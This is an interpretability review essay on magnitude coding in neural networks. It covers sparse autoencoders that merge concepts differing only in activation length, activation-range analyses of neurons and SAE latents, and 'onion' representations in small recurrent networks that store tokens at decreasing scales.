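The TopK encoder in the table gives A a coefficient of 0.5 and B a coefficient of 5. If the decoder directions have length 1, as in the SAEs that Costa and colleagues describe, the SAE reconstructs A with length 0.5 instead of 1 and B with length 5 instead of 3. With k = 1 and no pre-encoder bias, changing the weights and biases can't fix this. A latent whose pre-activation is at most 0 at x = 0 and exactly 1 at x = 1 must have a pre-activation of at least 3 at x = 3, so it would tie with or beat any latent that gave B the correct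 coefficient of 3.

ReLU latents that switch on at 0.5 and 2 can reconstruct both activations accurately, but with a larger sparsity penalty. To equal 1 for A, the first latent has to rise by 2 for each unit of length, so it equals 5 for B. The second latent must then cancel the excess with a decoder direction of −d and a coefficient of 2. The coefficients for B add up to 7, compared with 3 for a single latent, so the penalty is more than twice as large. In a dictionary of limited size, the second entry is also better used for something else, such as reconstructing another concept.

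Training should therefore favour one latent for both concepts whenever their activations differ only in length, but this is rarely true of real concepts. If B usually occurs with other features, an SAE may reduce its error by giving B a latent whose direction includes some of those features. The two concepts would then have separate latents, but direction would distinguish them rather than length, and the latents would work less well when B occurred without those features.

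### Length and the number of active latents

Length can change the list of active latents even when one concept is involved, because the sparsity penalty affects short and long activations differently. Take an SAE without an offset, and write Dc for the sum of its decoder directions weighted by the coefficients c. Multiply the activation h by a positive number t, and write the new coefficients as t·c. The training loss for this activation is then

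‖t·h − D(t·c)‖² + λ(t·c₁ + t·c₂ + …) = t²·[‖h − Dc‖² + (λ/t)(c₁ + c₂ + …)]

The factor t² doesn't affect which coefficients give the lowest loss, so the best code for the longer activation is t times the best code for the original activation under a penalty of λ/t instead of λ. An activation three times as long effectively has a third of the penalty, so it can activate more latents. If the penalty depends on the number of active latents rather than the size of their coefficients, as it does for JumpReLU SAEs, the same calculation gives λ/t², or a ninth of the penalty.

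For example, suppose the dictionary has two orthogonal directions and λ is 1. The best coefficient for each direction is the activation's projection onto it minus λ/2, or zero if that is negative. The activation (1, 0.2) has the code (0.5, 0), with one active latent. Tripling the activation to (3, 0.6) gives the code (2.5, 0.1), with two active latents. An analyst could interpret the second latent as an additional concept, even though only the activation's magnitude has changed.

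A strong penalty can remove A altogether. With λ = 2, the same formula gives coefficients on the shared ray of 1 − 1 = 0 for A and 3 − 1 = 2 for B, so the SAE would leave out A and represent B with its magnitude reduced from 3 to 2.

These results describe the best possible code for a fixed dictionary, which a trained encoder only approximates in its single pass. They don't apply to TopK SAEs, which usually have no sparsity penalty. Without an offset, the k latents that best reconstruct h also best reconstruct any multiple of it.

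### What rescaling the inputs removes

Dividing every activation in a dataset by the same constant preserves their relative lengths. For example, dividing by 2 changes the lengths of A and B from 1 and 3 to 0.5 and 1.5, so B is still three times as long as A. By the derivation above, this affects the best codes only as a stronger or weaker penalty would, and a different choice of λ can undo that effect.

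Dividing each activation by its own norm makes A and B identical, so no SAE trained on the rescaled activations can distinguish them, whatever its architecture. Finding no magnitude coding in the norm after this rescaling is therefore not evidence that the original activations lacked it.

Normalising each activation to unit length removes any information coded in its norm, but information coded in one feature's coefficient can survive if the activation also contains other features. Suppose a second feature, orthogonal to d, always has a coefficient of 5. The activations for A and B are then (1, 5) and (3, 5), which become about (0.20, 0.98) and (0.51, 0.86) at unit length. They still differ because normalising turns the difference in coefficient into a difference in direction.

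### Clusters on inner and outer circles

Zhang and colleagues extended the tests on artificial clusters from single latents to groups of latents that are active together. They first used eight non-overlapping clusters. A single latent reached an F1 of 1 on a cluster at the edge of the data. A cluster surrounded by others was harder to separate. In ReLU SAEs with about nine active latents per input, the best single latent scored 0.405 and the best group, of seven latents, scored 0.887. In TopK SAEs with seven active latents, F1 rose from 0.441 for one latent to 0.958 for three. These are the best results from ten training runs, so they show that suitable latents can emerge, but not that they usually do.

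In a second dataset, twelve partly overlapping clusters lie on inner and outer circles. Latent activity in the empty space between clusters also counted as an error in the F1 score. A ReLU group of four latents raised F1 from 0.71 to 0.93 for a cluster on the outer circle, while a group of five raised it from 0.28 to only 0.63 for one on the inner circle. These results don't isolate the effect of distance from the centre, because the inner cluster overlapped with three others and the outer cluster with only one.

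The same dataset provides a closer test of concepts that share a direction. For each cluster, Zhang and colleagues identified the latents that were active on all of its training points, then the region where all those latents were active. For inner clusters, this region contained 92–95% of the neighbouring cluster farther out along the same radius. For outer clusters, it contained 70–73% of the neighbour farther in. Overlap between the clusters explains some of this, but is less likely to explain the asymmetry. A latent that points outward tends to stay active as the activation gets longer, so even several latents together may mark a cluster's inner boundary better than its outer one.

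Zhang and colleagues also measured how well flat boundaries separate real classes. They used activations from the vision model DINOv3 for photographs in ten classes, and sentences from Yelp reviews grouped by star rating. They fitted a linear support vector machine, which finds the flat boundary with the widest margin, to every pair of classes and to each class against all the others. If the classifier makes no errors on its training data, the two groups' convex hulls do not touch. Among the photographs, the tench was the easiest class to separate from all the others and the chain saw was the hardest. Among the reviews, one-star sentences were the easiest and four-star sentences were the hardest.

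Groups of ReLU latents helped even with the easy classes. Five latents raised F1 for the tench from 0.446 to 0.768, and three raised it for one-star sentences from 0.541 to 0.590. A group gave the best ReLU score for 13 of the 15 classes. But for 12 of the 15, the best score from either architecture came from a single TopK latent. This fits the analysis of biases and competition above, since a TopK latent's boundaries depend partly on the latents it competes with, so one latent can have several boundaries.

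Poor separability in real data may have a cause other than magnitude. Four stars lie between three and five, much as A lies between the absent case and B. But four-star sentences could also be hard to separate because each sentence is labeled with the rating of its whole review, and many of them would fit equally well in a five-star review.

### The coefficient keeps the length

An SAE that reconstructs activations accurately must also reproduce their lengths. The decoder's directions and offset are the same for every input, so the coefficients must contain any information in the length. The shared latent along d has a coefficient of 1 for A and 3 for B, so a threshold of 2 on that coefficient separates the concepts. The half-space argument rules out a latent that is active for A alone, but it doesn't show that the SAE has lost the distinction between A and B.

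Most of the information loss occurs when an analyst records only which latents were active. Hindupur and colleagues did this when they calculated F1, counting a latent as active if its coefficient exceeded one millionth. In their six-cluster data, a latent with weights of length 1 and no bias that points straight at a near cluster would have a coefficient of about 1 on that cluster and about 1.5 on the two far neighbours. The points in each cluster have a standard deviation of about 0.15 in any direction. The latent's F1 would be 0.5 if any activity counted, but about 0.93 if only coefficients between 0.5 and 1.25 counted. The low scores of the ReLU SAEs are therefore due to the scoring rule as well as the architecture.

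An analyst can also lose the distinction by interpreting a latent only from its top examples, the inputs on which its coefficient is largest. The top examples of the shared latent would all be instances of B, so the analyst would name the latent after B and interpret every instance of A as a weak B. An analyst who sampled inputs from the whole range of coefficients, as Bricken and colleagues did for their Arabic-script latent, would see instances of A too.

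Costa and colleagues trained several kinds of SAE on images of handwritten digits and ranked the latents in each by how often they were active and by their average coefficient. In their MP-SAE, the most frequently active latents resembled pen strokes, while those with the highest average coefficients resembled whole digits. In the ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, the two rankings picked out similar latents, so recording only which latents were active would have lost less information there than in the MP-SAE.

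Even with the coefficients, the analyst must still decide where one concept ends and the next begins. The sparsity penalty shifts the values, from 1 and 3 to 0.5 and 2.5 in the example with λ = 1, and overlapping features add noise to them. Even a clear gap between two groups of values could occur within a single scale, such as temperature, if few inputs have middle values, so the analyst must also check how the network responds to each range.

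## Units whose meaning changes with activation strength

One neuron can respond to several concepts. If each concept produces values in a different range, we can still tell from the neuron's value which one is present. Researchers have looked for such ranges in neurons and in SAE latents. In these studies, a neuron is one entry of an activation, so its value is the coefficient along one axis of activation space, not the norm of the whole activation, and it can be negative.

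### Ranges on single neurons

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, studied BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B on texts labelled by class, such as film reviews by sentiment or news stories by topic. For each class, they ranked a layer's neurons by average absolute activation and called the top 30% salient. In GPT-2, positive and negative film reviews shared more than 60% of their salient neurons. This is weak evidence that those neurons respond to both classes, because a neuron whose activation is always large ranks high for every class.

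They then plotted each neuron's values separately for each class. Each class's values formed roughly a bell curve, and on salient neurons the curves for different classes often had different centres. The abstract calls the overlap between the curves minimal, but the amounts reported in the appendix vary widely. For BERT on 14 categories of encyclopedia article, 86% of the comparisons between two classes had an overlap below 25%. For Llama on texts expressing six emotions, only 4% did, and 42% had an overlap above 75%. The researchers had trained BERT, but not Llama, further on these classification tasks, so some of the separation may come from that training. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025), citing earlier work, reports that a neuron's categories overlap across the segments of its activation range rather than each occupying a separate segment.

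For a few neurons, Haider and colleagues also compared texts from the bottom, middle and top of a class's range. One Llama neuron was mainly associated with science and technology news. Texts near the middle of its range were about microprocessors, while those near the top combined technology and business, with topics such as Wi-Fi subscription plans. Texts near the bottom supposedly leaned towards world news and sports, but one of them was about an IBM supercomputer. A language model identified these themes after the researchers had told it the class labels and each text's position in the range, so its labelling was not blind. Even if the themes are right, they could lie on a single scale, such as how commercial a technology story is.

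The main experiment tested whether the ranges allow more precise interventions. For each neuron and class, Haider and colleagues took the range within 2.5 standard deviations of the neuron's average for that class, which covers about 99% of a bell curve. They masked the neuron (set it to zero) only when its value fell in that range, and compared this with masking it every time. The table gives the results for Llama with 30% of the neurons in one late layer masked. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and was 7.0 before any masking.

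| Texts | Masking | Accuracy lost on target class (points) | Accuracy lost on other classes (points) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | whole neuron | 93.4 | 66.0 | 12.8 |
| News topics | range only | 93.5 | 48.4 | 8.0 |
| Emotions | whole neuron | 79.5 | 69.6 | 11.6 |
| Emotions | range only | 79.7 | 59.4 | 8.1 |
| Encyclopedia categories | whole neuron | 99.2 | 91.2 | 12.2 |
| Encyclopedia categories | range only | 98.6 | 66.3 | 7.9 |

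Range masking removed the target class as thoroughly as masking the whole neuron did. Other classes lost less accuracy than under whole-neuron masking, but still about half or more. Much of this follows from how the range is defined. Since it contains nearly all of the target's values, masking it should affect the target about as much as masking the whole neuron, while other classes keep whatever values fall outside it. If two bell curves have the same spread and their centres are one standard deviation apart, the range for one class also contains 93% of the other's values, falling to 31% at three standard deviations. The experiment therefore confirms that the classes have different distributions on these neurons, but the differences could be much smaller than "distinct ranges" suggests.

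### Ranges on SAE latents

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026), by a partly overlapping team, compared neurons with JumpReLU SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B and a version of DeepSeek-R1 distilled into an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The five datasets covered parts of speech, named entities, news topics, emotions and encyclopedia categories.

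They listed the 80 units (neurons or latents) with the highest average value for each concept, and measured overlap as the number of units on every list divided by the number on at least one list. For the four parts of speech, overlap was about 38% for Gemma's neurons and about 18% for an SAE with roughly 16,000 latents. An SAE with 65,000 latents had even lower overlap on all five datasets. But this measure has the same weakness as the salience ranking. In the smaller SAE, for example, one latent had values between roughly 400 and 560 on news stories, which would put it on every topic's list even if those values distinguished the topics well.

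Their second measure therefore uses the values themselves. Let f₁ to fₖ be the distributions of one unit's values for k concepts, let M be the average of these distributions, and let H be entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The unit's separability score is

D = √{[H(M) − (H(f₁) + … + H(fₖ))/k] / log₂ k}

The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Averaged over all units, it was higher for the two SAEs than for Gemma's neurons. On news topics, the SAEs averaged 0.65 and 0.71 and the neurons 0.37. On emotions, the SAEs averaged 0.43 and 0.45 and the neurons 0.32.

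These scores are square roots, so they look larger than the information they represent. If the concepts are equally common, a single activation value provides a fraction D² of the information needed to identify the concept. That is about 14% for a neuron with a score of 0.37 and about 50% for a latent with a score of 0.71. Fereidouni and colleagues also give a score of 1 to any unit that is active for only one concept, so an SAE can raise its average by having more such latents, even if none of its latents use different activation ranges for different concepts.

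They then tried to remove one concept at a time by changing the activation just before the model's output step. Full masking sets the chosen units to zero, and range masking works as in the earlier study. Their method, APP, uses a unit's current value to estimate the probability that the target concept produced it. If that probability is 0.9, APP reduces the value to a tenth of its size. AURA, an earlier method, multiplies all of a unit's values by the same factor, which depends on how well the unit separates the target from the other concepts. The table shows the results for parts of speech in Gemma, using one of the SAEs with 65,000 latents.

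| Method | Accuracy lost on target (points) | Accuracy lost on other concepts (points) | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full masking | 67.6 | 67.6 | 1.71 |
| Range masking | 67.6 | 62.4 | 0.74 |
| APP | 58.1 | 27.8 | 0.34 |
| AURA | 61.5 | 20.9 | 0.36 |

On Gemma, AURA had the largest gap between accuracy loss on the target concept and on other concepts in 14 of the 25 combinations of dataset and representation, even though it ignores where a value falls in the unit's range. APP had the smallest increase in perplexity in all 25, and most often had the largest gap when Fereidouni and colleagues measured the model's confidence instead of its accuracy. Adjusting the suppression to a unit's current value therefore made the intervention gentler, but not consistently more selective.

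Separability also predicted selectivity for full masking, with a correlation of 0.66 versus 0.77 for the average of the partial methods. Since full masking ignores a unit's activation ranges, some of this correlation probably comes from units that represent a single concept. When APP removed parts of speech in the DeepSeek model, perplexity rose by 7.1 with the SAE and by 0.3 with the model's own neurons.

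### Labelling from the strongest examples

If a unit has different meanings in different activation ranges, the way researchers choose examples determines which meanings they see. When concepts A and B share one latent and B activates it more strongly, the top examples show only B, even if 90% of the tokens that activate the latent contain A.

This problem appeared early in work on vision models. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which describes a method for labelling neurons automatically, found that its descriptions fit the 0.1% of images that activated a neuron most strongly fairly well, but that many images in the top 1% and 5% showed quite different concepts. The paper attributes this partly to the test set, which had few images of each complex concept.

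For language models, the practice of sampling evenly across coefficient values goes back to Bricken and colleagues. They wanted to correct a weakness in their earlier work, because many neurons that respond to unrelated things seem to have a single meaning if one looks only at their top examples. They divided the values between zero and the maximum into 11 equal intervals and sampled from each. One researcher, who didn't know which units were neurons and which were SAE latents, scored how well each of 412 intervals from 162 units fitted a single interpretation of the whole unit. The median score was 12 out of 14 for latents and 0 for neurons, and higher intervals fitted better than lower ones.

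Bricken and colleagues also automated the procedure. They gave Claude 2, a language model, ten examples from a unit's top interval, two from each of the twelve others, and some random and contrasting examples. Claude wrote an explanation and, in a separate conversation, used it to predict the unit's values on new text, again drawn from every interval. An earlier method by Bills and colleagues tested explanations on top examples and random text. For a rarely active unit, this approach mainly tests whether an explanation can distinguish large values from zero.

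Interval sampling can also miss a concept. If the concept accounts for a tenth of the tokens in its interval, two random examples will both miss it 81% of the time. Even when sampling does expose a second concept, naming it requires a separate label for each range, and Bricken and colleagues asked Claude for only one short explanation per unit.

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) groups the activation values of each neuron in a vision model into ranges and explains each range separately. In a manual inspection of 128 neurons, about 85% responded to unrelated concepts across their ranges. Mu and Andreas had earlier found that 31% of neurons responded to unrelated concepts when considering only the highest values. According to the 2023 paper, the clustering algorithm may have created some ranges with little meaning. In *Towards Utilising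 a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024), images with middling values revealed a bias that a vision model had learned, while images with the highest values did not.

Some recent work still relies on the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. According to Haider and colleagues, a 2025 method by Kopf and colleagues clusters these inputs for a neuron and has a language model summarise each cluster. This can find several concepts among the strongest activations, but not one that occurs only at middling values. An audit in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) likewise judges each latent from up to eight contexts that activate it most strongly.

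### How overlapping directions produce separate ranges

Two concepts can activate a neuron in separate ranges without sharing a direction. In a network with two neurons, for example, "violin" could have the unit direction (0.28, 0.96) and "gravel" the unit direction (0.96, 0.28). If each concept has a coefficient of 5 when present, the activations are (1.4, 4.8) for "violin" and (4.8, 1.4) for "gravel". If the coefficients vary by about 10%, the first neuron's values form two well-separated ranges, one around 1.4 for "violin" and one around 4.8 for "gravel".

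The activations for "violin" and "gravel" both have a norm of 5, and both concepts have the same coefficient, so they differ only in direction. This neuron's value is the projection of each activation onto the first axis, and it is higher for "gravel" because "gravel" lies closer to that axis. A researcher who looked only at this neuron could still conclude that it represents "violin" at low values and "gravel" at high ones. In a second network that does use magnitude coding, the activations could be (1.4, 0) and (4.8, 0), and the first neuron would have the same values.

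| Measurement | Different directions | Magnitude coding |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the first neuron | 1.4 and 4.8 | 1.4 and 4.8 |
| Norm | 5 and 5 | 1.4 and 4.8 |
| Cosine similarity of the activations | 0.54 | 1 |
| Value of the second neuron | 4.8 and 1.4 | 0 and 0 |
| "Violin" activation after raising the first neuron to 4.8 | (4.8, 4.8) | (4.8, 0), the same as "gravel" |

The same thing can happen with an SAE latent, because its encoder also projects the activation onto an axis. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a latent at a slight angle to the feature it should have learned could behave inconsistently at low values. Suppose the encoder tilts 10 degrees away from the right feature and towards an unrelated, orthogonal one. With no bias, a coefficient of 5 on the right feature gives the latent a value of 4.9, while the same coefficient on the unrelated feature gives 0.9. High and low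 values of the latent can then mean different things, even though each feature has its own direction.

To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher can compare the concepts' directions in the whole activation space. Real activations contain many other features, so the researcher takes the average activation for each concept and subtracts the average on similar inputs that contain neither. The two resulting vectors point the same way but differ in length under magnitude coding, and point in different directions if the concepts do. As a second check, the researcher can remove the shared direction from the activations and test whether a probe can still separate the concepts. It should fail if only magnitude distinguishes them. The concepts must appear in matching contexts, or the probe could succeed by using words that tend to accompany one of them.

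An intervention tests how the network uses the difference. In the example, raising the first neuron from 1.4 to 4.8 turns "violin" into "gravel" under magnitude coding. If the concepts have different directions, the same change produces (4.8, 4.8), the sum of both concepts with coefficients of about 3.9, so the network should behave as if both were present. A complete switch would support a shared direction, but whether the two ranges along that direction represent distinct concepts or degrees of one still depends on how the network uses the values between them.

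The separability score and the masking experiments use each unit's distribution of values separately, so their results fit either explanation. Different directions are the simpler explanation, since concepts with different directions usually have different average values on many neurons. Small differences on each neuron can add up to a large one. Suppose the averages of two classes differ by half a standard deviation on each of 2,500 neurons, with independent Gaussian noise. The two distributions overlap by about 80% on any one neuron, but a suitable weighted sum of all the neurons separates the class averages by 0.5 × √2,500 = 25 standard deviations. A linear probe would therefore distinguish the classes almost perfectly.

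In the experiments by Fereidouni and colleagues, the norm alone also could not have distinguished the classes. Both models use a normalisation layer to rescale the activation just before the output step, so a model can label two classes correctly only if their activations have different directions at that point. The classes could still differ only in the coefficient of one feature, and testing that would require the baseline comparison.

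## A network that stores different items at different magnitudes

The clearest known case of magnitude coding comes from Csordás and colleagues, who trained small recurrent networks to repeat a list of tokens. A recurrent network reads its input one token at a time and stores all the information it retains in a single vector, the hidden state. In the smallest networks, each token appears to add a vector whose direction is much the same wherever the token occurs in the list, and whose length depends on the token's position. The final hidden state is the sum of these vectors, so the relevant magnitude is the length of each token's vector, not the length of the whole state.

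### The repeat task and the closing gate

Each input consisted of one to nine random tokens from a set of 30, with repetition allowed, followed by a marker. The network then had to output the same tokens in the same order, with each output becoming the next input (autoregressive decoding). Csordás and colleagues used hidden states of 48 to 1,024 entries and trained five networks of each size on a million sequences. On new sequences, the networks with 48 entries repeated 95% of the sequences without error, and those with 64 entries repeated 97%. Larger networks made almost no mistakes.

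The networks were gated recurrent units (GRUs). At each step, a GRU computes a candidate vector u from the new token and the old state, then mixes it into the state h entry by entry:

new h = (1 − z)·old h + z·u

The gate z has a value between 0 and 1 for each entry. A value of 1 overwrites the entry, and a value of 0 leaves it unchanged.

In a network with 1,024 entries, different groups of gates close abruptly at different times, so each position's token is frozen in its own group of entries. In a network with 64 entries, all the gates close gradually and together. Each token then enters the state with weight z, and every later step multiplies that weight by 1 minus the new gate value. If the gates are 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005 for three successive tokens, and we ignore the effect of the old state on u, the first token ends with a weight of 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.995, or about 0.47, the second with about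 0.05 and the third with 0.005. Each weight is roughly a tenth of the one before. Csordás and colleagues call the result an onion representation, because the tokens form layers of decreasing size.

### Peeling off one token at a time

Suppose tokens a and b have the orthogonal embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the scales for three positions are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence a, b, a produces the state a + 0.1b + 0.01a, which equals 1.01a + 0.1b. The sequence a, a, b produces 1.1a + 0.01b.

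To decode a state, the network outputs the token with the largest coefficient, subtracts that token's embedding at the current scale, and moves to the next scale.

| Scale | State for a, b, a | Output | State for a, a, b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01a + 0.1b | a | 1.1a + 0.01b | a |
| 0.1 | 0.01a + 0.1b | b | 0.1a + 0.01b | a |
| 0.01 | 0.01a | a | 0.01b | b |

The first subtraction must remove exactly 1a, because removing all of 1.01a would delete the last token along with the first. In autoregressive decoding, the network receives the token it has just output as its next input, which identifies the embedding to subtract.

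The same two directions are active in both starting states, whose cosine similarity is 0.996, so you can't distinguish the sequences from a list of active features. You can distinguish them by the coefficients, whose decimal digits mark each token's positions. For example, the 1.01 for a has a 1 in the first and third places because a occurs in those positions. Sequences that repeat a single token give states that differ only in magnitude. The sequences a; a, a; and a, a, a give a, 1.1a and 1.11a.

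A sparse autoencoder with one latent for a and one for b could preserve all of this in its coefficients, but its training objective barely penalizes small errors in them. If it reconstructed 1.01a + 0.1b as a + 0.1b, it would lose the third token, but the squared error would be only 0.0001, about 0.01% of the state's squared norm. The MP-SAE described earlier also works by repeated subtraction, and *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) cites onion representations among the reasons for building it. But the paper proves that what remains after each step is orthogonal to the direction just removed. With directions for a and b in its dictionary, the MP-SAE would therefore remove all of 1.01a in its first step and list each token only once.

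Csordás and colleagues also built a simplified model in which each scale is 0.4 times the previous one. They trained only the token embeddings and the output layer, and all five copies repeated every validation sequence correctly. The factor must be below 0.5 so that the current token outweighs all later ones combined. At 0.4, the later scales total at most 0.67 times the current one. At 0.6, the sequence a, b, b, b would have a coefficient of 1 for a and 1.18 for b, so the decoder would start with the wrong token.

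### Three hypotheses about the hidden state

Csordás and colleagues found the magnitude code after first testing two explanations in which the network stores the sequence in directions.

Under the first hypothesis, each position has its own subspace, a set of directions that no other position uses. To test this, the researchers transplanted parts of one hidden state into another. Suppose one run has read X, d, Y, c and another has read b, 4, a, 1. Copying the values in the subspaces for positions 1 and 3 from the second run into the first should make the network output b, d, a, c. To look for such subspaces, a search procedure learned a rotation of the hidden state and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position, while the network's weights stayed fixed.

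The second explanation was that the network stores bigrams, or pairs of neighbouring tokens. After outputting b, it could find the stored pair (b, d) and output d. This lookup is ambiguous when a token occurs twice, so it could not be the whole mechanism. The test replaced the two pairs that contained a given token. A network with separate position subspaces should also pass this test.

The onion hypothesis came last, after Csordás and colleagues noticed the gradually closing gates. They learned a vector E for each token and a scale s for each position j, then replaced one token with another by editing the final state:

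h′ = h + s ⊙ (E[new token] − E[old token]), with s = g·γʲ + β·j + δ

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and g, γ, β and δ each have a separate learned value for every entry of the state. The table gives the accuracy of all three interventions.

| Entries in hidden state | Position subspaces | Bigram subspaces | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
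| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

When Csordás and colleagues fixed γ and β at 1, which removes the learned decay, the onion intervention reached only 21%.

Csordás and colleagues checked whether the zeros for small networks arose because the search procedure fails on small hidden states. They trained GRUs that received blank tokens instead of their own outputs during decoding. In these networks, the same procedure found bigram subspaces with 95% accuracy at 64 entries and position subspaces with 100% accuracy at 128, so it can find linear codes in small networks that have them.

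The onion scores are harder to interpret, because the intervention also works on the largest networks, which keep positions in separate subspaces. Csordás and colleagues suggest that it works there because it has a separate decay rate for each entry, which lets it approximate gates that close at different times. This flexibility also weakens the result for small networks. If one entry shrinks by a factor of 0.1 between positions and another by 0.5, the vector (1, 1) becomes (0.1, 0.5), which points 34 degrees away from the original. An accuracy of 87% is therefore possible even if the direction changes somewhat from one position to the next. The other evidence for a shared direction is that the gates in the 64-entry network close at the same time and that both linear interventions fail.

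A learned intervention can also perform part of the computation that researchers attribute to the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) found that non-linear maps fitted for interventions scored almost perfectly throughout a network's training, while linear maps followed the network's performance more closely. The onion intervention has much less freedom than a general non-linear map. It has 2,176 learned parameters for a 64-entry network, and its edit depends only on the old token, the new token and the position. The network must still decode the whole sequence from the edited state. But the token vectors are fitted to make the edit succeed, whereas the subspace tests transplant values that the network itself computed on another input.

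### What a probe can recover

Csordás and colleagues then trained several probes to recover the sequence from the final state. The table compares 64-entry GRUs that received their own outputs during training with GRUs that did not.

| Probe | GRUs trained with feedback | GRUs trained without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Multilayer perceptron (MLP) | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| New GRU decoder without feedback | 0.25 | 0.98 |
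| New GRU decoder with feedback | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Onion probe, which subtracts each token it finds | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The scores probably count whole sequences, because a random guess among 30 tokens would already be right about 3% of the time. A linear probe should still find the first token in an onion code, since the network's own output layer is linear and that token has the largest coefficient.

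Later tokens are much harder to read. In each of the eight three-token sequences of a and b, the coefficients of a and b add up to 1.11, so the coefficient of a determines the whole state.

| Coefficient of a | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token is a | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Second token is a | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
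| Third token is a | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

Identifying the first token takes one threshold, the second takes three, the third seven, and the ninth 511. A linear probe has only one threshold, while an MLP can combine many but has to learn where to put them, and the gaps between them shrink with every position.

Csordás and colleagues conclude that decoding an onion representation is impossible without feedback. Their results show only that the probes they trained did not learn to decode one without feedback. The state determines the sequence, so some large enough network could compute all nine tokens at once. A network with several layers could also subtract one token per layer. However, a researcher using ordinary probes would still get a near-zero score on a state that contains the entire sequence.

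### Scales as a way to save dimensions

Csordás and colleagues attribute the magnitude code to limited space. A network that stored positions in directions would need a different direction for every combination of token and position. They count 300 combinations, but 30 tokens and nine positions make 270, and they don't explain the difference. Either number is far more than 64. An onion code needs only 30 directions, one for each token, and these can be exactly orthogonal even in a 48-dimensional space.

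*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes a similar count for recurrent networks that recall their inputs after a delay. If d features each have to persist for τ steps, the hidden state must distinguish d(τ + 1) combinations of feature and age.

Superposition is the usual way to fit this many combinations into a small space. It requires sparse features, and these are sparse because at most nine of the 270 combinations are present at once. Superposition and magnitude coding both save dimensions. In superposition, features interfere with each other, but a reader can look up any of them directly. Onion layers require high precision, and a reader has to remove the larger layers before it can reach the smaller ones.

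Lack of space can't be the whole explanation, because the networks trained without feedback repeated every sequence correctly at 64 entries, and a linear probe recovered 89% of the sequences from their hidden states. A mostly linear code therefore fits in 64 dimensions, yet the networks trained with feedback learned the onion code instead. Space mattered more at 48 entries, where the networks with feedback repeated 95% of sequences but those without it did not solve the task well.

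### Recurrent networks that turn as well as shrink

*Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands* (Sharma, Proca and colleagues, 2026) studies a related task in which a network must output each input after a fixed delay. In a linear recurrent network, every step multiplies the hidden state by the same matrix W, so an input that enters along the vector v lies along Wˢv after s steps. The input stays on one ray as it ages if W only shrinks vectors, but has a different direction at each age if W only rotates them. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) describes memories of the same general form, in which the recurrent matrix moves each stored item to a new "address" at every step.

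Sharma and colleagues found that in linear networks with two hidden entries, each input's vector both turns and shrinks as it ages, so the vectors for successive ages form a spiral into the origin. This happens partly because the training loss penalizes any nonzero projection onto the readout vector at ages before or after the input is due. If the vectors for all ages lay on one ray, every age would contribute to the output. The network can reduce these unwanted contributions by turning the vectors away from the readout vector until their output is due.

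An onion code avoids the leakage by subtraction, but the networks in this experiment had no feedback to identify what to subtract. This fits the result from Csordás and colleagues that GRUs without feedback learned position or bigram subspaces instead. On the delay task, limited space led a nonlinear network to drop inputs entirely instead of storing them at smaller scales. With five inputs and two hidden entries, it kept three inputs at a delay of one step, but only the most important one at a delay of three.

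An older account of GRUs can describe both geometries. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) approximated the hidden states of GRUs that copied digit sequences as sums of digit vectors, each bound to a role, such as the digit's index from the left. The binding is a tensor product, which multiplies every entry of the digit vector by every entry of a role vector. When role vectors have many entries, the same digit has a different direction in each position. A role vector with one entry only changes the digit vector's magnitude, which gives an onion code. The two descriptions therefore differ mainly in how many dimensions they use for position.

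### Whether a sum of scaled embeddings is still linear

An onion state is a weighted sum of token embeddings, which resembles what the linear representation hypothesis predicts. Whether it counts as a counterexample depends on how the hypothesis is defined and what we treat as the features. If the features are combinations such as "a in position 1" and "a in position 2", they satisfy the addition half of Olah's definition, because the state is the sum of their vectors. But they violate the scaling half, because multiplying the vector for "a in position 1" by 0.1 turns it into the vector for "a in position 2" rather than a weaker version of the same feature.

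A linear probe also cannot recover the features at any position after the first, as the thresholds above show. The code therefore does not meet Olah's definition or the separate requirement of linear readability, but it is consistent with the looser idea that an activation is a sum of feature vectors.

Yao and colleagues describe the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as equivalent. No invertible linear map can give the layers of the onion code separate directions, because every such map keeps the layers on one ray at the same relative distances. A non-linear map that extracted each decimal place could give every position its own direction.

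A defender of linearity could treat the coefficient of a as a single quantity, such as how soon a is due, but only if each token occurs once, so that a larger coefficient means an earlier position. In the three-token example, where tokens can repeat, a coefficient of 1 means that a occurs only in the first position, 1.01 means the first and third, and 1.1 means the first and second. The value 1.01 isn't an intermediate degree of anything. By the criterion of use, the three coefficients represent distinct contents, since each leads the network to output a at a different set of steps.

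### How far the result extends

The onion code emerged only in small networks, and larger ones stored the same sequences in separate subspaces. Csordás and colleagues argue that large language models may face similar pressure to save space, because they represent a huge number of features in a comparatively small residual stream. This is a reason to look for magnitude coding in large models, but it is weak evidence that they use it. Language models can also save space through superposition, and GRUs without feedback used linear codes at the same size as the GRUs that used onion codes.

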